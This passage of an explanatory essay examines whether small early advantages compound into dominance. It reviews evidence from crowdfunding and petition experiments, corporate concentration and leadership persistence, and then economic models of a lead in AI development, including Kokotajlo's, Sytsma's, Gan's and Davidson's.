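*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar effect on later research income in the United Kingdom. In the whole sample, early grants made no difference to other academic results, but women who won them gained more citations and influence than women who did not.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that an early failure can also teach useful lessons or spur people to work harder, and that less determined researchers may drop out, leaving a stronger group behind. If they do drop out, a comparison that includes only the scientists who stayed would make failure look more helpful than it was.

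### Whether bigger head starts bring bigger gains

These experiments establish that early success can cause later success. For a small lead to grow into dominance, though, a bigger lead must also bring a proportionately bigger gain. In a second Kickstarter experiment, van de Rijt's team gave some projects nothing, some a donation of 1% of their goal from one donor, and others 4% from four donors. Later donors supported 32% of the projects given nothing, 74% of those given 1%, and 87% of those given 4%.

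The first donor therefore raised a project's chance by 42 percentage points, while the next three together added 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. The 100% ceiling might exaggerate the slowdown but does not seem to be the main reason for it. If later donations arrived independently and at the same rate for every project in a group, the three percentages would correspond to averages of about 0.4, 1.3 and 2.0 donations per project. The first donor would then have added about 1 donation and each of the next three about 0.2.

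van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, then returned to petitions with a larger experiment. They posted 400 similar petitions about economic inequality on Change.org and gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures at the start. Leaving out people who signed more than one of the petitions, the average number of new signatures was 0.47, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 starting signatures to attract one more. With the repeat signers included, it was not statistically significant.

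The petition results imply a feedback strength, γ, of about 0.2, since new signatures rose by about 70% while starting signatures rose almost twelvefold. The same method gives about 0.3 for going from one Kickstarter donor to four. Both estimates are uncertain, and the Kickstarter one also depends on the assumption about how donations arrive, but they are far below the level at which one side takes everything. At a γ of 0.2, a 5% edge would grow to only about 6%.

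*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* argues instead that the website experiments and the Dutch grants roughly fit Pólya's urn, because the recipients' advantage stayed fairly stable over time. In this model, a lucky early success multiplies the expected rate of later success by a constant factor. That fit would suggest a γ close to 1. However, a single permanent boost, such as a grant that impresses every later reviewer, would produce the same stable advantage without any further feedback. The experiments that varied the size of the head start can better distinguish these explanations, and their results suggest weaker feedback.

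The experiments by van de Rijt and colleagues may understate the feedback in other settings. Change.org shows the most popular petitions on its home page, but the researchers kept the starting signature counts too low to qualify, so they measured only how people respond to seeing a higher count. Popular petitions also reach more people because supporters pass them on to friends. The researchers think several such mechanisms together could produce a much stronger effect.

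## What happens to leading firms

Companies compete for decades and for far larger stakes than a petition or a song download, so their record is a better guide to whether small edges compound in practice. The share of an economy held by the largest firms doesn't show whether the same firms stay on top. An industry whose biggest firm always makes 40% of sales is highly concentrated, but no firm dominates it if a different one takes that place every five years.

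### A century of rising concentration

Since 1918, the US tax authority has published tables that sort corporations into size bands and give the number in each band and their combined finances. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised a century of these tables and estimated how much the largest corporations held. The boundary of the top 1% usually falls inside a band, so they fitted a curve to estimate the sizes within it. Adding up the top bands instead gave almost identical results.

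| Group and measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, share of assets | 70% (early 1930s) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1%, share of assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Top 1%, share of sales | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| Top 1%, share of profits | 60% (1918) | 79% (1974) |

In 1959 the top 1% of corporations sold 1.5 times as much as all others combined, and by 2018 they sold four times as much, which implies that their sales grew about 1.7 percentage points a year faster. In manufacturing, the top 1%'s share of assets rose from 67% in the 1930s to 85% in the 1970s and 95% in the 2010s. In services, it rose from 46% to 57% and then to 87% over the same periods, so most of the increase came after the 1970s.

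The top 1% contained about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010, as the total number grew from 463,000 to 5.8 million. This growth could inflate the figures, since every hundred tiny new firms make room for one more large firm in the top 1%. Kwon and colleagues checked for this by following the 5,000 largest businesses and by comparing the top 1% with the top 10%, and found similar trends. Studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends.

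An industry in the tax tables is also much broader than a market. A restaurant chain that opens in a hundred towns raises national concentration but adds a competitor in each town. Kwon and colleagues note that concentration in particular product or local markets may fall as large firms expand into more of them.

The best-known account of the rise since the 1980s is *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, by David Autor and colleagues (2020). They argued that changes in technology and trade shifted sales towards the most productive firms in each industry, which spend a smaller share of their revenue on wages. Consistent with this, the biggest firms' sales grew much more than their workforces, as the largest 1% of firms by employment had 55% of jobs in 1979 and only about 60% in the 2010s. The account also fits the fall in workers' share of the US economy, which has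 been about five percentage points since 1980 and larger in industries that became more concentrated, according to the IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024).

A superstar firm can emerge even if its advantage over rivals doesn't grow. Suppose one firm can charge 10% less than its rival. If each 1% cut in price raises unit sales by about 2%, the cheaper firm sells about 1.2 times as many units as its rival. If customers start comparing prices online and each 1% cut now raises sales by about 10%, it sells about 2.9 times as many. The firm's advantage hasn't compounded, because its cost advantage is the same and neither firm's past sales have affected its chances.

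### Scale, market power or luck

In an earlier version of their paper, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022) attributed the century-long trend to economies of scale. Modern production methods often cost more to set up but make each additional unit cheaper. Productive firms sell enough to justify the setup cost, so they adopt these methods and expand. Smaller firms keep the older method and survive because their products are not perfect substitutes.

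The main evidence is that concentration rose in the industries and periods in which firms put a larger share of their investment into research and information technology. It also rose with the number of breakthrough patents. In several kinds of manufacturing, concentration accelerated in the 1940s, when factories built for the war turned to civilian mass production. In restaurants, it began to rise around the 1960s, when the big chains emerged. Over periods such as twenty years, industries that became more concentrated also increased their output faster, which would be surprising if leading firms had mainly used their position to restrict supply and raise prices.

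Other explanations fit the timing less well. Manufacturing became concentrated mostly before trade took off in the 1970s, while services, which countries trade less, became concentrated mostly afterwards. Concentration had no significant relationship with the number of antitrust cases the US Justice Department filed or with its antitrust budget. The published version of the paper still leaves the cause open, and in a later summary Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma call establishing it "inevitably challenging". The tax tables don't show whether a company grew by making better products, by buying its main rival, or behind rules that kept newcomers out.

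Luck could in principle produce a similar pattern. Suppose firm sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and every firm's assets rise or fall by about a third each year at random. The top 1% of firms would then go from holding 70% of all assets to 97% in 87 years, even though no firm was better than another. This calculation probably exaggerates luck's role, because it ignores new firms and closures, and because large firms usually grow or shrink by a smaller percentage than small ones. Kwon and colleagues (2022) set random growth aside partly because it does not easily explain systematic differences between industries.

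Some economists attribute the trend to market power, citing rising markups. The IMF article reports that the average markup of publicly traded US companies rose from about 20% in 1980 to 60%. But a markup compares a product's price with the cost of making one more unit, so it leaves out most spending on research and software. A firm that spends more on these needs a higher markup just to break even. Kwon and colleagues found that profits as a share of sales fell until the 1980s and rose only slightly afterwards. The top 1% of corporations were more profitable than the rest throughout the century. If size had made firms steadily more profitable, this gap might have widened, but it did not noticeably do so.

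### How long leaders last

Individual tax records are confidential, so we cannot tell from the century of American data whether the leading firms of 1930 were still leading in 1960. Economists who have studied the question in other data disagree. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that leaders tend to last because their superior capabilities change slowly. The opposing view, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, is that innovators soon displace them.

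*Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007) compared how long firms stayed in the lead with how long they would by chance alone. Without such a benchmark, economists could disagree about whether twenty years at the top is a long time. Dennis Mueller had faced the same difficulty in *Profits in the Long Run* (1986), a study of whether high profits last, and acknowledged that his conclusion about their persistence rested on a subjective judgement.

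Chance alone can keep a leader in place for decades. Suppose two equally capable firms are five percentage points of market share apart, and the gap typically moves by one point a year, up or down at random. The follower has only about a one in four chance of catching up within 20 years, and would need about 55 years to have an even chance. A firm may therefore lead its industry for a generation because it started ahead and market shares move slowly, even if it is no better than its rival and gains no advantage from leading.

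Sutton's data covered 45 narrowly defined Japanese industries, such as beer, margarine and cash registers, from the mid-1970s to 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there, so leaders seldom grew by buying rivals. He found that the typical yearly change in a firm's market share increases with the square root of that share. The share of a firm with 40% of the market therefore typically changes by twice as many percentage points as that of a firm with 10%, but by only half as much relative to the firm's size. He attributes this to larger firms receiving more shocks of the same size, which partly cancel out. Being large therefore gives a leader some protection from bad luck, as having extra coins did for Anna.

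In a working version of the paper, Sutton (2004) used this pattern to predict how often the second-largest firm in each industry would overtake the leader if their shares moved at random. The table starts from the fifth year of the data.

| Years later | Industries in which the second firm had overtaken the leader | Number expected by chance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2 to 6.0 |
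| 5 | 9 | 8.2 | 3.7 to 11.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.1 | 7.1 to 16.4 |
| 15 | 11 | 14.7 | 9.4 to 18.9 |

Leaders lasted slightly longer than expected by chance, but the difference is within the range that luck could explain. When Sutton repeated the analysis from four different starting years, the results for two of them fell outside that range. No newcomer to the data overtook a leader in any of the 45 industries. In the four most concentrated industries, no firm overtook the leader, but almost no overtaking would be expected there by chance either, because the leaders began far ahead and market shares barely moved.

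A second test used the 18 industries in which the top two firms had changed places at least once before the last two years of the data. Sutton split the time after the first change in half. If the firms were equally good and their shares moved at random, they would have an even chance of changing places again in the second half, so the expected number would be nine industries. It happened in only five, and a result that low would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Once a firm had moved ahead, it tended to stay ahead. As with Heckman's urns, the cause could be either feedback or a lasting difference in ability.

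Sutton doubts that any single mechanism is responsible, because similar industries behaved so differently:

- Cash registers went from electromechanical machines to electronic ones and then to computer networks, and market shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage.
- Margarine makers also introduced new products constantly, but rivals copied every success so quickly that market shares hardly changed.
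- The two largest makers of pocket calculators stepped up their innovation together, and both gained share at the expense of everyone else.
- In photocopiers, the third-largest firm gradually caught up through innovation and then shared first place with the old leader for 15 years.

In the late 1970s, brewers fought a "packaging war" with oddly shaped containers and new can sizes, and market shares stayed stable. In the 1980s, however, the fourth-largest brewer, Asahi, launched a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. The market leader, Kirin, eventually launched its own dry beer, but over the next decade it never sold as well as Asahi's. Sutton suggests that brewers reacted differently to the two innovations because they had different beliefs about whether each would work, and an outside economist has no good way to measure such beliefs.

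### Leaders have become harder to displace

*Declining Industrial Dynamism* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2020) found that the rate at which industry leaders in the United States were displaced rose for several decades from 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000. One of its measures is the chance that a firm among its industry's top four by sales will no longer be in that group four years later.

Between 1970 and 2000, leaders became easier to displace while the largest corporations' share of the economy grew. The top 1% of corporations held 85% of corporate assets in the 1970s and 93% in the 1990s. The same leaders gaining share cannot fully explain this rise in concentration.

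The period since 2000 looks more like compounding. In *Declining Industrial Disruption*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021) attribute most of the fall in displacement to leading firms' investment in their own software. Amazon and Walmart use such software to manage stock and speed up deliveries, and Google and Facebook use it to target customers. A firm that wins sales can afford more of this software, which helps it keep its position. Mergers, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying were less convincing explanations, because the gap between top firms and the next tier on these measures did not change when displacement fell. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen puts spending on proprietary software at $250 billion a year and finds that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately.

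Bessen and colleagues disagree with Kwon and colleagues partly over wording. Software is expensive to write and almost free to reuse, so a firm that invests heavily in it is exploiting a kind of scale. But Bessen and colleagues describe a change that started around 2000, while Kwon and colleagues see a trend that is a century old.

Even in the work of Bessen and colleagues, no firm takes the whole market. They describe a "natural oligopoly" in which a few large firms use software to differentiate their products. They also found that leaders in industries with higher markups were more likely to be displaced, perhaps because high prices attract challengers. A firm can also keep first place in a declining industry, as many newspapers have.

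### Why better firms don't take over

Productivity data allow a more direct test of whether an edge leads to dominance, because they measure how good a firm is separately from its size. Syverson (2010) reports in *What Determines Productivity?* that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured labour, equipment and materials. In China and India the average ratio is more than five.

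These edges are large. If plants multiplied each year in proportion to their productivity, as bacteria multiply in proportion to their fitness, the better American plant in such a pair would go from 1% of their combined output to 99% in about 14 years. Yet the worse plants are still operating. De Loecker and Syverson (2021), in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity*, find that more productive businesses do tend to be larger, more profitable, faster-growing and more likely to survive. But something limits how far ahead they get.

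Rising costs are one limit on a leading firm's market share. Suppose each extra tonne costs a plant more than the last, because it has to pay overtime or run older machines. Suppose also that, at any level of output, an extra tonne costs Anna half as much as it costs Ben. Each expands until one more tonne costs as much as it sells for. If the cost of an extra tonne rises in proportion to output, Anna produces twice as much as Ben, so even this large advantage gives her only 67% of the market.

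Customers' tastes and locations also limit how far a leading firm can expand. Some people prefer Ben's product even at a higher price, so Anna has to keep cutting her price to win the customers who like her product least. Distance has the same effect. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so the best concrete plant in the country cannot serve a building site a thousand miles away, and a mediocre local plant can survive there.

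Management is harder to expand than machinery. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen surveyed more than 700 medium-sized manufacturers in four countries and scored each on 18 practices, such as how it set targets and promoted staff. Syverson reports that moving from the bottom quarter of scores to the top quarter was associated with 3% to 8% higher productivity. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the gap between firms in the top and bottom quarters for productivity. The worst scores were common in family firms that had passed to the founder's eldest son and in firms that faced weak competition. Good management evidently does not spread quickly by itself, even though consultants sell advice on it.

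Economists have argued for a century about whether management limits how large firms can grow. Lenin believed that economies of scale would let the whole Soviet Union run as one giant firm, according to BFI's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a summary from an economics institute at the University of Chicago. That view helped inspire Ronald Coase's work on why firms have boundaries at all. Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma say generative AI might make large organisations easier to run, which would raise any such limit, but they also suggest that future technology might make it easier for separate firms to coordinate.

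A firm that overcomes these limits still needs time to hire people and build plants, and its edge may not last that long. Syverson reports that 60% to 80% of a productivity advantage typically remains after one year. At 80%, the log gap halves in about three years. A plant that starts out twice as productive as its rival would be about 25% more productive after five years and 8% more productive after ten. If its edge initially let it grow four percentage points a year faster than the rival, and this growth advantage faded at the same rate as the productivity gap, the plant would end up only about 22% larger than a rival that started at the same size.

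Some of the gap may be permanent, however. De Loecker and Syverson note that when economists allow each business to have its own long-run average, only 30% to 40% of a departure from that average remains after a year. On this reading, temporary advantages fade quickly, but some businesses stay better than others indefinitely. The limits on size would then have to be the main reason those businesses have not taken over.

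Firms' growth also seems to have become less responsive to productivity. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that American firms' hiring had become less sensitive to changes in their productivity, even though those changes had become more varied. The IMF article describes a decline since the late 1980s in the movement of workers from shrinking firms to growing ones. These findings fit poorly with the idea that superstar firms rose because markets became better at rewarding productivity. Both could be true if the best firms gained sales without hiring many more people, as the employment figures roughly suggest.

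Most productivity studies measure output by revenue, so a firm that can charge more because it has few competitors looks more efficient than it is. Syverson finds that firms' productivity differs even more when researchers count physical units instead, because efficient producers tend to charge lower prices, which hides part of their advantage in revenue figures.

### Slower copying from leaders

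A productivity advantage fades partly because rivals learn from the leader. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that this diffusion has slowed in the United States, and that the slowdown can account for most of the signs that American business has become less dynamic. EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), a report from a Washington policy group, describes how slower diffusion does this. When followers learn less from the leader, the technological gap widens. Followers are then less likely to catch up, so they become discouraged and try less hard. The leader faces less pressure and eases off too, and fewer start-ups enter because the barriers look higher.

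Here, unlike in increasing dominance, a leader can become more secure while investing less. The size of its lead depends heavily on how fast others copy it. Suppose a leader's own efforts add 5% a year to its advantage, and diffusion closes a fifth of the log gap each year. The lead then levels off at about 28%. If diffusion closes only a tenth, the lead levels off at about 65%. It could grow beyond these limits if followers become discouraged.

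Akcigit and Ates reached their conclusion by comparing models with broad economic trends, and other changes could produce some of the same trends. *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2022) uses patents to show that small firms' innovations were more incremental in the 2000s than in the 1990s. Followers may therefore have fallen behind because their ideas were weaker, even if they could learn from leaders as easily as before.

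Diffusion of knowledge from leading firms may have held up better than Akcigit and Ates suppose, at least for inventions that firms patent. *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.* (Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examines patents that combine technologies in new ways. The largest firms' share of these patents fell until around 2000 and has rebounded sharply since. After 2001, knowledge from these firms' novel patents also spread more, relative to knowledge from other firms' novel patents. But a patent has to describe the invention it protects, so this evidence doesn't cover technology that firms keep secret, such as the software that runs their warehouses.

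## Models of a lead in AI

In August 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. Many people had assumed this would require a sudden leap. Kokotajlo started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster.

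Kokotajlo reasoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years would often have been enough to conquer the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and an air force could shoot down planes 30 years older than its own until it ran out of ammunition. If progress ran 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much, and he thought such leads fairly common. The leader could use everyone's published ideas while keeping its own secret, so it would have more ideas to use than any rival, even if it produced fewer than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

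Critics objected that a project that kept everything to itself would earn less than rivals that traded. Kokotajlo later found that he had made a different mistake by unknowingly measuring the lead in two ways.

### Ideas and clock time

Suppose a leading laboratory gains 100 useful ideas a year, 10 from its own work and 90 from public research. Its rival uses the same 90 and discovers 9 of its own. If the leader is 300 ideas ahead, its lead in time is about three years, because the rival needs that long to reach the leader's present level. Then AI makes everyone's research ten times as fast, so the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the rival 990. The lead in ideas now grows by ten a year, but the lead in time falls to less than four months, because the rival can gain 300 ideas in that time.

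Kokotajlo estimates that this speed-up reduces the lead needed for world domination from 30 years to three. But 30 years at the old pace and three years at the new pace both produce about 3,000 ideas. The leader is 2,700 ideas short in either case, and at ten a year it would need 270 years to make up the difference.

He explained the two measures with a pair of identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart and accelerate. The distance between them grows because the first car is always moving faster, but the second always passes a given point three seconds after the first. The same is true of projects that keep all their ideas secret. Now suppose that as the second car sets off, a tailwind, representing public research, starts to push both cars nine times as hard as their engines do. Seven seconds later, the distance between them is the same as it would have been without the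 wind, but the second car can cover it in about a third of a second.

How long a lead lasts therefore depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own research. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the example, such a company would use 1,000 new ideas a year, 300 of them its own and 700 public. Even if its rival had only the public ideas, the lead would take nine years to grow from 300 ideas to 3,000, unless research kept accelerating.

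*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws a similar distinction between improvements that a developer feeds back into its own research and those that pass to others. When some improvements pass to a rival, a lead can grow in absolute terms while it shrinks in proportion. Suppose each of two laboratories grows continuously, at a yearly rate of 50% of its own level plus 10% of its rival's. Their combined level then grows at 60% a year, and the difference between them at 40%. If one starts out twice as capable as the other, the difference is about seven times as large after five years, but the leader is only 1.3 times as capable as its rival.

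### A gap that levels off

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds diffusion into a model of two competing economies. The report, written for the American research organisation RAND, covers the period when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can, enters production. Let x be the log gap between the leader's technology and the follower's. In the simplest version, x changes each year by

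φ + λ × x.

Here φ is a steady advantage that lets the leader improve faster, and λ is the effect of the existing gap on its own growth. If λ is below zero, the follower catches up faster the further behind it is, because it has more to copy. The gap stops changing when the two terms cancel out, which happens at

x = φ/|λ|.

If φ is 0.1 and λ is −0.2, the log gap settles at 0.5, with the leader 1.65 times ahead. At that point, the follower gains as much from copying as the leader gains from its advantage of 0.1 a year. If the leader loses that advantage, the log gap halves about every three and a half years. In Sytsma's simulations, φ is temporary, so a negative λ on its own would eventually bring the economies level.

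If λ is instead positive, better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, and a larger lead grows faster than a smaller one. With λ at +0.2, a leader that is 1.65 times ahead becomes 100 times ahead in about 11 years, even with no further contribution from φ. The log gap grows by more each year, whereas under a constant difference in growth rates it grows by the same amount each year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar equation to show that copying makes a follower look faster than it is. Suppose a follower is 30 steps behind and advances five steps a month, one through its own research and four by copying. The leader also advances five steps a month, so the follower stays six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as the gap closes, so it takes about 12 months to catch up. In the paper's main example, which also has a six-month lead and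 a 12-month catch-up time, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

Gan inferred that percentage, rather than measuring it, from estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. With steady research speeds, an eight-month lead would imply that 58% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, and a four-month lead would imply 94%. In the model, the leader can also slow down without being overtaken, although the follower can get closer, as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is one step a month in the example.

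### Feedback from using AI

In Sytsma's full model, a leader can pull away even if its technology spreads. The model adds z, the log gap in how much each economy's use of AI adds to its workforce. Leaving out temporary advantages and shortages of hardware, the two gaps change each year by

technology: λx × x + β × z

deployment: ρ × x + λz × z.

The new terms are β, the improvement in technology that comes from experience using it, and ρ, the extra use that better technology brings. The symbols λx and λz are the rates at which the two gaps close or widen on their own.

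Suppose both rates are negative and the technology gap stays at x for a while. The deployment gap then settles at ρx/|λz|, which pushes the technology gap up by βρx/|λz| a year. Diffusion pulls it down by |λx| × x. The upward push is stronger if

βρ > λxλz.

Each gap would close on its own, but each widens the other, so both keep growing. The table assumes that both rates are −0.2 and that the leader starts 10% ahead in technology and deployment.

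| β and ρ | βρ (threshold 0.04) | Leader's position after 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.3% ahead | 0.2% ahead |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 10% ahead | 10% ahead |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | Twice the follower's level | About 180 times the follower's level |

The threshold separates very different long-run outcomes, but crossing it may make little difference within a few decades. Suppose the economies start level and the leader has a permanent technological advantage of 0.1 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.19, the leader's technology is 2.8 times as good as the follower's after 20 years. If they are both 0.21, just above the threshold, it is 3.4 times as good. In the first case, the gap would eventually level off at about 170 to one. Most people would call that dominance, even though the feedback is too weak to keep the gap growing forever.

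Using more AI also requires chips, data centres and electricity. If hardware limits deployment, a richer leader can buy more of it, use more AI, learn more and become richer still. Let μ be the effect of the income gap on the growth of the hardware gap, and λh the rate at which the hardware gap closes by itself. When investment responds quickly to profits, this loop makes the lead grow if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

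A shortage of hardware can therefore protect a leader, but only if the leader invests heavily. If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.003, the bottom of Sytsma's range, β would have to be about 13 for the lead to grow, far above the simulations' maximum of 1. With μ at 0.1, the top of the range, a β of just over 0.2 is enough. Sytsma bases the lower value of μ on recent spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a percent of world output, and the upper value on a wartime level of mobilisation, about 10% of output a year.

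### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing most of the values at random from wide ranges. The leader began with temporary advantages lasting from three months to two years, which then faded. A "decisive economic advantage" is Sytsma's term for a situation in which feedback keeps widening the leader's lead and the follower cannot restore the balance in time to matter. Averaged over all the runs, the results after 20 years were:

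| Result | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Feedback too weak to sustain a lead | 21% |
| Lead tends to grow, but income gap is less than a hundredfold | 28% |
| Leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

A longer head start hardly changed the share of runs in the first row, which stayed close to 20%. It mainly affected how far ahead the leader got. The share of runs with a hundredfold gap ranged from 39% with a three-month head start and slow investment to 62% with a two-year head start and fast investment.

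Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx, which represents self-reinforcing AI progress. Of the other 82 runs, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and two on the loop between technology and deployment. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

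The 51% depends on the range assumed for λx, so it should not be read as the probability of dominance. Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes it positive in about five-eighths of runs. A positive value always makes the lead tend to grow, because no values of the other parameters within their ranges can offset it. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the rest. Someone who thought self-reinforcing progress unlikely could therefore use the same model to conclude that dominance on this scale is rare.

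The upper limit for λx is especially doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves by about 1.4 a year on a logarithmic scale and assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast. If half of the extra progress matters for technology as a whole, and a quarter of that stays with the leader, the leader's technology improves about 0.5 a year faster than the follower's. But this is a constant difference in growth rates, so it belongs in φ. Using it as λx makes the difference grow with the lead. Starting from a log gap of 0.1, a constant difference of 0.5 a year would put the leader about 160 times ahead after ten years, while a λx of 0.5 would put it nearly three million times ahead.

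The ranges for β and ρ also favour growing leads. Both run from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for either. Even when λx is negative, random draws from these ranges satisfy βρ > λxλz about 86% of the time. However, only about 44% of the runs with a negative λx ended with a tendency to diverge, probably because hardware shortages broke the loop in many of the others.

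The runs in the middle row of the table are less alarming than they sound, because the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. The United States is already much further ahead of most countries than that. These runs count as decisive because of where the equations eventually lead, but that outcome may come long after the conditions the equations describe have changed.

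According to a footnote in Sytsma's report, the gap becomes very large but eventually stops growing if followers catch up more strongly as they fall further behind. Its final size depends on how quickly catching up strengthens. Suppose λx is 0.1 when the economies are nearly level and falls by 0.05 for each unit of log gap. It reaches zero at a log gap of 2, so the gap stops growing when the leader's technology is about seven times the follower's. If λx falls by only 0.02 per unit, the gap stops growing at about 150 times. Self-reinforcing progress could therefore produce either a large but limited lead or something close to dominance.

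### Whether a follower can intervene

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and hardware construction. "Ecosystem containment" limits the markets in which the leader can sell its AI, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchases. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20 in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

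| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

The columns differ partly because of the size of the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, AI progress remains strongly self-reinforcing. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI in its own research might do much better, but it would be harder to impose. The right-hand column is based on about 80 runs.

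Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing progress, in which strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if it began early enough. It fits the other runs less well, because going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate, and strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

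The results don't show whether a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose these controls. It would probably need help from the countries that make chips or buy AI services, but the model includes only two economies. The model also leaves out what the policies would cost the country that adopts them.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who made Forethought's argument that AI could make larger economies grow faster, illustrates it with a formula. If output starts at Y0, then after t years it is

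Y0/(1 − kY0t).

The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so the growth rate doubles when output does. Suppose the follower starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 3% a year, while the leader starts with an output of 1.1 and therefore a growth rate of 3.3%.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 53% |
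| 20 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 28 | 14 | 6.3 | 70% |
| 30 | 110 | 10 | 92% |

The leader's share passes 99% about three months after year 30. The balance between the countries barely changes for the first two decades, and nearly all the divergence happens in the last few years.

The lead in time never changes. The follower needs three years to reach an output of 1.1, and it is still three years behind when the leader's output is 110. Both sides follow the same path at different times, as with Kokotajlo's cars. A three-year lead is a small difference in output when growth is slow but an enormous one when output doubles every few weeks.

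The formula gives the leader infinite output shortly after year 30, so it must fail before then. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth of this kind requires the time for each pass through the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. This is the time between generations if AI designs better AI, and it includes construction time if an economy builds robots that build factories. Once this time cannot fall any further, growth may still be very fast, but output is no longer on course to become infinite by a particular date.

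A limit on the speed of growth also limits the leader's advantage. Suppose neither economy can double its output in less than a year. The leader reaches this speed three years before the follower and doubles about three times in between, after which both grow at the same rate. The leader ends up about eight times as large, with 89% of their combined output. In general, if the clock-time lead is L and the shortest possible doubling time is D, the final ratio is

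2^(L/D).

A 99 to 1 split of output needs a lead of about 6.6 doubling times, which is more than six years if output doubles every year. A six-month lead would be enough only if output could double every 27 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but most economists would doubt it.

Davidson made a similar calculation for a single company with a monopoly on advanced AI. If it owned $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, and the rest of the world owned about $400 trillion, its capital would have to double nine times to overtake everyone else's. If the monopoly lasted nine months, that would mean doubling every month. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he thought this unlikely. He later called it more plausible, because software improvements might take AI far beyond human ability before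 rivals caught up.

Even a country that outgrew the rest of the world might lose its lead when its technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson suggests it could make the lead permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90% of world output might use a temporary advantage to take most of the rest of that energy.

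Economic dominance would not necessarily give a country a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons still prevent the United States from dictating to it. A much richer country might eventually find a way to disarm its rivals, but that would depend on weapons and defences, which neither Davidson's formula nor Sytsma's model addresses.

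### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's formula leaves out trade, which is why he thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

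Having more than half of world output is not enough if the country cannot make what it needs. No country can produce advanced chips alone, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half before could still have more than half afterwards. It might prefer to withdraw gradually, so that its growth slowed but its output never fell. If output eventually doubled every few weeks, the country would soon recover what it had lost. The threat of withdrawing might even win it a trade deal that preserved its advantage.

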